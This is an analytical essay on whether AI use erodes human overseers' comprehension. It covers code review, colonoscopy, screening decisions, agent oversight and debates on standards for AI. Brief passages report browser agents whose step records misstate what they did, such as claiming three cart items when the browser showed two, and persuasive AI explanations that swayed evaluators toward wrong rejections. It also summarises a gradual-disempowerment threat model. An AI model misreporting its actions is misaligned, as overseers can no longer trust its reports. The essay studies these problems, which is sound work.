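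Longer documents can lower a measure of comprehension even when overseers work as they did before. A director who reads 120 pages of each pack would get through 45% of the 2023 pack but only 41% of the 2025 one. A survey of how much of the pack directors read would therefore show a decline over the years when they took up AI, whether or not AI contributed to it.

A heavier workload can also make reviewers less critical. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite Bert Huang's study of appeals courts that received a surge of immigration cases after the September 2001 attacks. Huang's results suggest that these courts then found fewer problems in trial courts' rulings on civil cases, a separate part of their work. If the courts had adopted an AI research tool in the same year, someone comparing their decisions before and after would have wrongly attributed the change to the tool.

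### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Reviewers in one group of offices caught 27% of the errors in test documents before their offices adopted AI, and now catch 22%. Reviewers in a second group of similar offices, which never adopted AI, also started at 27% and now catch 24%. The best office anywhere catches 40%.

| Comparator | Detection rate | Gap from today's 22% |
|---|---|---|
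| Official standard | 100% | 78 points |
| Best practice | 40% | 18 points |
| Past practice | 27% | 5 points |
| Counterfactual, estimated from the offices without AI | 24% | 2 points |

The offices without AI got worse by 3 points, and the offices with AI would probably have done the same if they hadn't adopted it. Subtracting those 3 points from their fall of 5 leaves 2 points of erosion to attribute to AI. A before-and-after comparison would make that effect look two and a half times as large, and blaming AI for the whole shortfall from the official standard would make it look 39 times as large.

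Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes *parallel trends*, which in the standard case means that without the treatment (here, AI), results in the treated group would have changed in the same way as results in the group that never received it (*Synthetic Parallel Trends*, 2025). *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that nobody can test this assumption, because we can't observe how the treated group would have changed without the treatment.

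Researchers can still look for signs that the assumption is wrong. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the differences between the groups over time, checking whether the data are good enough to reveal diverging trends, and calculating how much the conclusion would change if the trends did diverge. Suppose the offices in the example adopted AI because their workload was growing unusually fast. They might have fallen to 22% anyway, in which case AI caused no erosion. If instead they were better run than the others and would have lost only 1 point without AI, then AI caused the other 4.

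The comparison offices must also be unaffected by AI, even indirectly. Their reviewers may not use AI but still receive longer documents because the people who write them do. If the longer documents caused 1 of the 3 points that the comparison offices lost, both groups would be at 25% without AI. The total erosion would then be 3 points, 2 of them from the reviewers' own use of AI. Similarly, Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments became rarer even on code changes with no detected AI use. That could be a trend unrelated to AI, or AI could have given the same reviewers more code to review.

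Even if all the assumptions hold, 2 points is a small difference to measure. With 1,000 chances to catch an error in each group and period, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. Narrowing it to between 0 and 4 points would take about 7,200 chances in each group and period, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. The BMJ's first test paper, with 607 reviewers and nine major errors, provided about 5,500 chances in total.

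Studies often have no comparison group. The Polish study that Sánchez found, for example, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. They detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez notes that the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

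Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it, which is not a significant change. The seven inexperienced ones went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but after adjustment this change was not significant either. The trial had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't show whether the inexperienced group would have improved more without it. By the last phase, they had about 17 months more practice, which could have made up for any skill they lost by relying on AI.

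### Finding people who still work without AI

Comparison groups that work without AI are becoming harder to recruit. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers (METR, 2026). Developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's effect on speed.

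A trial with overseers could fail in the same way. Judges who agree to work without AI may be the ones who read most carefully. If so, comparing them with other judges would exaggerate how much AI erodes comprehension. An institution that has not yet introduced AI could avoid much of this problem by measuring comprehension first and then giving the tools to its offices in random order. The offices still waiting would be the comparison group, although their staff might use AI on their own.

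### Individual and institutional baselines

An *individual baseline* is how much a typical overseer understood. An *institutional baseline* is how much the people involved in a decision understood collectively. If only five of a legislature's 100 members have read a bill, the individual baseline is very low, but the vote may still be based on somebody's understanding of the bill.

Bodkin and colleagues take the institutional view in their proposal for comprehension audits. An auditor would check that "some responsible human understands all key aspects" of a piece of work. They think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect, because research is collaborative.

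Individual and institutional comprehension can move in opposite directions. For example, three directors might each understand four of the ten important points in a board pack. Because they read different parts of the pack, they cover nine points between them. If they all switch to the same AI summary and each learn the same six points from it, each director understands two more points, but the board as a whole understands three fewer. A study that quizzed the directors separately and averaged their scores would show an improvement.

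Comparisons go wrong when they measure an AI system against one reviewer but the system replaces several. If a single BMJ reviewer catches 29% of errors, three independent reviewers could together catch as many as 64%. If an editor replaced all three with an AI system that catches 50%, the system would catch more errors than a single reviewer, but the journal might miss more than before.

### Which cases get studied

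Failures such as Centro and the 737 MAX attract far more study than successes, and good routine work leaves few records. Utah's archive, for example, contains the bad warrants that judges approved but not the applications they refused. If judges received 100 bad applications and refused 80, a researcher who read the archive would find the 20 mistakes but not the 80 correct refusals.

Selection can also make past overseers look better than they were. The BMJ's volunteers were probably more careful than its other reviewers, and institutions that keep detailed records may be better run than those that don't. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that judging in Utah is at least as good as in most states, in which case their results would overstate how well judges elsewhere perform.

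A baseline drawn from scandals is too low, so it can hide a real decline in overseers' comprehension. If researchers test volunteers first and everyone later, comprehension will seem to have fallen even if nobody has changed, because the volunteers set the baseline too high.

### Reporting a human baseline

People who evaluate AI systems also need human baselines, because a system's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. Their reports often omit basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

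*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what such reports should contain, drawing on earlier guidance by Wei and colleagues (2025). It covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but most of it applies just as well to tests of overseers. A report should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them. It should disclose likely sources of bias, such as recruiting every expert from one research group. It should also give the uncertainty in the results, the time allowed and the time people spent, the tools they had and what incentive they had to do well. Ideally, researchers should calculate in advance how many participants they need.

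The advice on incentives and time is harder to apply here. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a test will produce an artificially low baseline if it doesn't get people to perform well. In their sample text, experts have eight hours and can earn a bonus of up to $200. Those conditions make sense for testing whether an AI system can match experts at their best. But a judge on call in Utah reviews warrants alongside bail decisions and protective orders, sometimes late at night. Giving that judge eight hours and a bonus would help estimate how well judges can review warrants, but it would badly overstate how well they actually reviewed them before AI.

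A report on overseers should say how closely the test resembled their normal work, whether they knew it was a test, and whether the scores belong to individuals or groups. The BMJ trial does well on most of these points. Pantelides's figure of three to four hours for reading a board pack does not, because it comes from a firm's advisory work and has no stated sample size. If a later survey found that directors spent two hours, we could not tell whether directors had changed or the survey had reached different ones.

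## What AI use has changed in overseers' comprehension so far

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI than legislators, directors or judges have. They also review each other's work, leaving public records that predate AI coding agents. Software is therefore the best place to look for a change in oversight, although the records show only what reviewers did, not what they understood.

### Comments on code

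In *code review*, one programmer proposes a change to a program, and another reads the old and new lines and decides whether to approve the change. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty list where it used to report an error. Even if the new lines are correct, the reviewer has to work out which other parts of the program relied on that error. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird in 2013 that understanding the change was their main difficulty.

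Bodkin and colleagues cite that finding and use review activity as a rough sign of how attentive people are. They collected public code changes from 224 organisations that develop AI, from the first quarter of 2024 and from October 2025 to June 2026. Coding agents often leave a trace, such as a line in the description of a change that names the tool. Bodkin and colleagues found no such traces in early 2024, but found them in 17% of changes in the second quarter of 2026.

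The table covers changes that projects accepted, excluding those from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. The two middle rows are calculated from the paper's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
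| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

People reviewed changes without detected AI about as often as before. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

People reviewed about half of the changes from the 42 high-volume accounts in early 2024 but only a fifth in June 2026, while these accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 5% to 15%. With them included, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%. But in the 332 code repositories that were active in every quarter studied, that share rose from 76% to 78% over the same period, so the overall fall came from newer or less active projects.

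Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes without detected AI and to 36% for AI-assisted changes. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the drop per line came from changes getting bigger.

A bigger change with fewer comments probably got less scrutiny, but there are other possible explanations. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which nobody needs to read closely, and a few enormous changes can greatly raise the average. For example, a hundred changes of 300 lines and two of 20,000 average about 690 lines. Many projects also use AI reviewers, which may make the small points that people used to mention. The code may also have improved, leaving less to comment on.

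Most approvals also come without a comment on any particular line. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20 to 26% of changes got one, so there is little evidence of what reviewers understood about the rest.

### Why comments fell in both groups

If AI-written code were simply harder to review, comments should have fallen mainly on AI-assisted changes. They fell almost as much on the others.

The group without detected AI must also contain some AI-written code, so the 17% is a minimum. Several popular tools leave no trace, and some projects' procedures erase the traces. But hidden AI use would have to be very common to explain the whole fall in comment rates. If reviewers still wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines on code by people and 1.44 on code by AI, about 85% of the lines in that group would have to be AI-written to bring its rate down to 1.82.

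A simpler explanation is that reviewers have more to read. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted in a quarter rose 2.83-fold, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. If the amount reviewers had to read grew by the same factor and they wrote as many comments as before, their comments per thousand lines would fall to 35% of the earlier rate. The rate for AI-assisted changes fell by about that much, and a drop of that size is more than enough to explain the fall for changes people wrote without AI. Reviewers divide the same working day between both kinds of change, so more AI-written code also leaves less attention for code that people wrote.

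Volume is probably the main cause, but the study doesn't report how much code each reviewer handled. It also has no figures from before 2024, so comments may already have been declining. By October 2025 the comment rate for changes without detected AI had fallen to 72% of its early-2024 level, although only 3% of changes that quarter had traces of AI. Programmers were already using chatbots and code-completion tools in early 2024, so that period is not a baseline without AI.

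### Lost skill, less effort and more volume

Overseers might understand less because they have lost skill, are making less effort, or have more to review. An office could restore skill with practice, effort with better incentives, and attention to each document by limiting how much each person has to approve.

Suppose a reviewer used to catch 30 of every 100 errors and now catches 20. Her manager could first cut her workload to its old size. If she goes back to catching 30, the problem was the larger workload. If she doesn't, the manager could offer a bonus for each real error she finds, and an improvement would suggest that she had not been trying as hard. If she still catches 20 after both changes, she has probably lost skill.

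Nobody has published a test like this with overseers. Several experiments measure one of the three effects, but some tested learners, or doctors doing their own examinations.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The clearest evidence that AI use can reduce understanding comes from learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do two programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes, and the assistant could write the complete answer if asked. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

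Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Its statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 quiz points, so AI almost certainly reduced learning here, but the effect could be small or very large. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

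The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. This is unfortunate for future reviewers, who need to notice mistakes as well as follow the code. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI got better at finding errors because they ran into more and had to fix them alone.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

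| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
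| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The engineers who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to reduce understanding. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The best score is the average of only two people.

Keeping the comparison group free of AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

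None of these engineers was approving anyone else's work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* separates *deskilling*, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from *never-skilling*, in which novices never become good. The experiment is evidence about never-skilling, but it covered only about an hour. If the effect lasts, companies will have less skilled reviewers once today's learners take on that role, even if today's reviewers have lost no skill.

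### Endoscopists without their usual assistant

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in a *Lancet* journal. Polish endoscopists' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the 795 performed before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the 648 performed afterwards. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but other changes at the clinics might.

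The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no significant fall. Between the first phase and the last, six of its 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the endoscopists in the Polish study were still using it for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it on others. They suggest that the harm may be temporary.

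If so, part of it may be a loss of attention more than of skill. The AI system draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and someone used to the box may search less actively when it isn't there. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. But the Norwegians may instead have lost skill and regained it through practice, and the trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

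The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high after AI arrived as before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high (0.76 to 1.12). A true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both intervals and mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 24%.

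Endoscopists do the examinations themselves, so this evidence is most relevant to reviewers who must redo part of the work to check it, such as patent examiners who search for earlier inventions.

### Evaluators who see a recommendation

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), from Harvard Business School and other universities, tested something closer to an approval decision. They had 228 people screen 48 proposals and recorded 3,002 decisions. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-experts, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*. The proposals were entries to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas that address social problems. The recommendations came from GPT-4.

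One group of evaluators worked without AI, a second saw only the AI system's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Persuasive reasons increased this agreement, so explanations meant to support people's judgment partly replaced it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people relied more on an AI system when it explained itself, whether it was right or wrong.

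The evaluators' decisions still improved, at least in some conditions. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and the written reasons brought no further improvement. *Innovating with Generative AI*, which discusses a 2026 version of the research, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but the same recommendations with reasons did not. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI system persuaded some evaluators to turn down promising proposals, against the verdict of an expert panel.

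Evaluators can make better decisions without understanding the proposals any better. Suppose an AI system makes the right recommendation 75% of the time and an evaluator working alone is right 65% of the time. If she copies the recommendations without opening the proposals, her accuracy will rise by 10 percentage points even though she no longer knows what the proposals say. To find out whether this had happened, the researchers would have had to ask evaluators about the proposals or give some evaluators deliberately bad recommendations.

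The evaluators were doing an overseer's task, though most weren't experts. The experiment was too short for them to lose much skill, and everyone was screening the same kind of material, so the extra agreement most likely reflects reduced effort or reasonable trust in the AI system. The two are hard to tell apart, because it is often sensible to check a reliable adviser less closely.

The reviewer's job may also reward skipping checks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 items a day. If the share of items with an error falls from 10% to 0.1%, her chances to catch one fall from about five a day to about one every 20 working days. She can then skip the checking for weeks without anyone noticing,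 and her employer will struggle to tell her from a careful colleague.

### People who check what an agent did

Users of AI agents often have to judge a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, with 12 people each. The studies used an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

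In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. They and the agent got the wrong result in 16 of the 31 attempts that finished without a technical failure. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

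In the third study, researchers designed a display showing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The confidence result is still a reason not to judge such tools by how well users think they understand the agent's work.

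Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can describe a sensible plan and then skip the page that contains the answer. Trusting the plan is a natural mistake, because a sensible plan is good evidence about a careful colleague's work.

These studies compared one display with another. None of them also had the same people check a human colleague's record of the same tasks, so they don't show how much AI has changed oversight. The BMJ's reviewers missed most of the errors in papers written by people, so a high rate of missed errors is not by itself a sign of harm from AI.

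*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they oversaw AI agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched the agents work and mostly reviewed the finished code. Some used shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

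One developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" because they had not written it. Another said that reviewing their own code was much faster than reviewing someone else's. Both were comparing an agent's code with their own, but a colleague's code would also have been unfamiliar. Programmers who switch from writing code to approving it therefore probably lose understanding, but reviewers who switch from approving a colleague's code to approving an agent's may not.

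Some of the developers still put as much effort into review. One read and approved every line of important code, and another said that agent-written code sometimes needed stricter review than a person's. Others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes, where mistakes mattered less. Several complained about how much work review took, because agents produced a lot of code and developers had to review it again after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

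### Better results with AI

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve the results of human checking. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which endoscopists found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. A 2026 review, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, finds that trials have consistently reported better detection with AI. Results in routine practice are more mixed. In Norway, AI helped inexperienced endoscopists but not experienced ones, while in Denmark the gain was significant only for experts.

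These gains are compatible with the Polish result, because AI can help doctors while they use it and still leave them worse at working without it. That decline could also make the trials overstate AI's benefit. If the same endoscopists treat both groups of patients and search less actively without AI, the group without AI will do worse than it would have done before AI arrived. A trial could avoid this by assigning AI to some clinics and keeping it out of others.

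The Swedish mammography trial is larger. It also resembles oversight more closely, because two radiologists normally read each set of images so that one can catch what the other misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI system scored the images and sent most of them to one radiologist instead of two.

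In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

For every 100 cancers, screening with AI support found about seven more than screening by the pair of radiologists it partly replaced, which is a demanding standard. This is good evidence that less human checking does not always mean worse checking.

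The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and the AI system, so the radiologists' own skill could have fallen while the joint result improved. That would matter most when the system fails, for example on a new type of scanner. A screening programme could test for such a decline by adding images of known cancers that the AI system had scored as low-risk and counting how many the radiologists still reported.

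## Whether a low baseline justifies a low standard

Many overseers approved documents before AI that they had not read, or whose faults they did not notice. One response is to demand no more of overseers who use AI. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Overseers understood little of what they approved before AI.
2. Their institutions worked acceptably anyway.
3. So the overseers' comprehension was not what made the institutions work.
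4. AI-assisted oversight should therefore not have to meet a standard that human oversight never met.

The first two steps are claims about the past, and the third is an inference from them. The fourth is about what rules should require, and it depends on the unstated assumption that whatever did make the institutions work will still be there when AI does much of the work.

### The cost of waiting for an ideal

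Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai come close to this argument in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022). They write that human decision-making in government is already complex, hard to inspect, prone to bias and too often unaccountable, so an agency should compare an AI system with the people who do the work now, not with perfection. Doing nothing also has drawbacks. Early in 2022 the US tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million unprocessed returns from the year before, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear them.

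Suppose that 1,000 serious errors reach an agency each year. Its reviewers catch 300 of them, and would catch 500 with the help of an AI system that nobody can fully explain. If a rule forbids the system until someone can explain it, 200 more errors get through each year.

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee recommended a similar rule, under which no AI system could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delay. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that such rules would keep AI out of the fields with the most to gain, even though the people making decisions there could not meet the standard either. In the Swedish mammography trial, requiring two human readers for every image would have meant detecting about seven fewer cancers in every 100.

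This is a strong case against demanding perfection, but it does not support a low standard. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai want officials to ask, case by case, whether a system would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". An AI system that left overseers understanding as little as before, with the same results, would fail that test.

### How little overseers understood

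The first step is mostly true of the individuals who signed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitting during deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case on air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that US administrative law adapted to such confusion. Courts check that an agency kept a record and gave reasons, and when they review the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct.

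The claim that overseers understood little of what they approved is less true of institutions than of individuals, because the person who signed could often rely on someone who understood much more, such as a committee's staff. The number of errors a single reviewer reports can also understate how many that reviewer noticed and how many several reviewers would catch together.

With that correction, the first step gives much less support to the conclusion, because AI may now do the work of that somebody else.

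### Whether the institutions worked

Centro's accounts and the 737 MAX are counterexamples to the second step, but a defender can reply that most accounts are sound and most aircraft safe. Unrecorded failures are a bigger problem. An unjustified search may never come before a court, and a patent that an examiner should have refused may simply discourage a competitor. The survival of these institutions is weaker evidence than it seems, because an institution can last for decades while making mistakes that mostly hurt people with no way to complain.

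The second step also conflicts with the usual case for AI. Coglianese and Lai list the Bay of Pigs, the *Challenger* explosion and the response to COVID-19 as failures of human decision-making. If institutions performed that badly, their record is a reason to change how they work and a poor guide to what is good enough. Someone who calls past human oversight awful can't also use it as proof that overseers need to understand little of what they approve.

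A low human baseline also doesn't show that AI would do better. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this inference the "Awful Human Argument". They reject it for decisions about people, because machines favour what can be put into numbers and cannot yet make the moral judgments such decisions involve. They argue that human and machine decisions differ in kind, not just in quality. Their objection is weaker when AI only helps a director find a contradiction in the accounts and doesn't make the decision.

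Some people who worry about AI also assume that institutions worked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work, for example, has to give some weight to their interests. It would have less reason to if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, because companies that gain economic power from AI can use that power to influence politics and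 culture.

A critic can accept this mechanism but doubt its starting point. If schools, news media and legislatures were already failing to inform people or respond to them, then weak institutions help dependence on AI take hold and may also result from it. People would hand over decisions sooner because the human alternative was poor, and would be slower to notice what they had lost. Remedies that rely on alert voters and capable regulators would also be less dependable.

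Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how well the three systems work, and they note in a footnote that they are not claiming the systems are just or fully satisfy people. Their argument can still hold if the systems work badly to begin with, because a bad institution can get worse. But the low baseline the critic points to is also a reason for concern, because an institution that already misses most errors in what it approves is badly placed to notice new ones.

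### The other safeguards

Even if the first two steps were true, the third would not quite follow, because a little comprehension can have a large effect. Police officers who know that a judge reads one application in ten closely, but not which one, have a reason to prepare all ten properly. When US patent examiners had less time for each application, they granted more patents, so their understanding evidently affected some decisions.

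Still, the third step contains an important truth. Other safeguards did part of the work, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Safeguard | How it helped when the overseer understood little | What AI may do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who understood their own text | They found many errors while writing | Weaken it, if they pass on AI drafts they have not worked through |
| Liability | Fear of a lawsuit or of losing a licence made people careful | Leave the penalty in place, but make it harder for a careful person to know what is wrong |
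| Opponents with a motive to object | Rivals, defendants and competitors searched for flaws | Strengthen it, unless both sides' systems miss the same flaw |
| Later correction | Appeals, amendments and retractions undid some mistakes | Weaken it, if mistakes arrive faster than anyone can correct them |
| Staff who could refuse | An accountant could decline to record a false payment | Remove it wherever nobody does the work by hand |

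The author's understanding is probably the most important of these, and the easiest to lose without noticing. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out that clients often follow a solicitor's advice without hearing all the reasoning. That is sensible because solicitors must be competent and independent, answer for their advice, and explain it when required. A solicitor who forwards an AI system's advice after a quick look is still liable for it but may be unable to explain it.

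Liability was always weaker than it looks, since Delaware's directors rarely have to pay for being uninformed. No opponent is present when a judge reviews a search warrant. Later correction depends on someone having the right to appeal and a person or body that has to answer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a judge's legitimacy rests on such arrangements, and asks what happens when an AI arbiter of a business dispute gets it wrong. An institution can keep its appeals process when it adopts AI, but it has to make that choice deliberately.

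Losing one safeguard changes what the overseer has to do. For example, suppose a first draft contains 100 errors. The author catches 80, the overseer catches 30% of the rest, and opponents catch half of what remains.

| | Errors in draft | Left after author | Left after overseer | Left after opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| AI draft, author catches only 20% | 100 | 80 | 56 | 28 |
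| Same, but AI makes a quarter as many errors | 25 | 20 | 14 | 7 |

Before AI, the overseer's comprehension could have seemed unimportant, because removing the overseer would have raised the final number of errors only from 7 to 10. In the second row, the overseer catches the same share of errors as before, but four times as many get through. To get back to 7, the overseer would have to catch 82.5% of errors instead of 30%. In the third row, catching 30% is enough again. The standard an overseer needs to meet therefore depends on how many errors the AI system makes and how many of them other people catch, neither of which can be inferred from the overseer's past score.

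AI might also take over some of the checking. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that people can't both save time with general-purpose AI and oversee it properly, because checking an analysis means doing it again. That is true of only some checks. If an AI system finds an old document that describes the same invention, a patent examiner can confirm the match in minutes. But to confirm that the system missed nothing, she would have to repeat the search. AI therefore saves more oversight time when errors are visible in the output than when they are omissions.

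### Is a higher standard for AI unfair?

The fourth step is partly a claim about fairness, and philosophers have debated a similar claim. Zerilli and colleagues wrote about algorithms that make or inform decisions such as whether to grant bail, and what explanation the people affected should get. They think critics hold these algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet.

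The reasons people give for their decisions often leave out what influenced them. A loan officer may cite an applicant's income after rejecting him for looking untidy. Supporters of this view cite an experiment, described by Peters (2022) in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Young (2022) reports that Bonezzi and colleagues suspect people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

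Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by how a thing is designed, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her evening better than an account of her neurons. They argue that explanations based on beliefs and desires are enough to justify human decisions, so we should not start requiring brain scans from judges, and similar explanations should be enough for algorithms. In their view, nobody should prefer a description of the algorithm's inner workings.

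Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give two arguments for a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. The first uses the 737 MAX. Saying that its software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that the design relied on a single sensor. The second argument is that engineers can inspect and change a design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. They infer that we are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default demand more of algorithms. They accept that serious enough drawbacks could override this default.

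Their second argument is that some algorithms have no beliefs we could cite. An image classifier might recognise dogs using an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that people have no word for. If we said it "believes dogs have four legs", we would be making that up, and the claim would not reliably predict what it does with the next picture. We could then explain it only by describing its design.

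The first argument is stronger than the second. The second shows that the familiar kind of explanation can be missing, but a description of the design may not help much either. An engineer can list every number in a large neural network and still not know why it made a mistake. Today's language models also complicate the second argument, because they readily give reasons in ordinary words. We would still need to know whether those reasons are the real ones, and the experiment with the swapped photographs raises the same question about people.

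Other philosophers accept that people are opaque but deny that this makes them equivalent to AI. Peters argues that giving a reason changes how people behave later. A judge who says she refused an application because it did not name the phone's owner will tend to refuse similar applications, to avoid looking inconsistent. The explanation tools Peters discusses describe an algorithm's output after the fact but do not commit the algorithm to acting consistently with that explanation. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that we can often explain a person's decision from shared social norms, even when the person can't.

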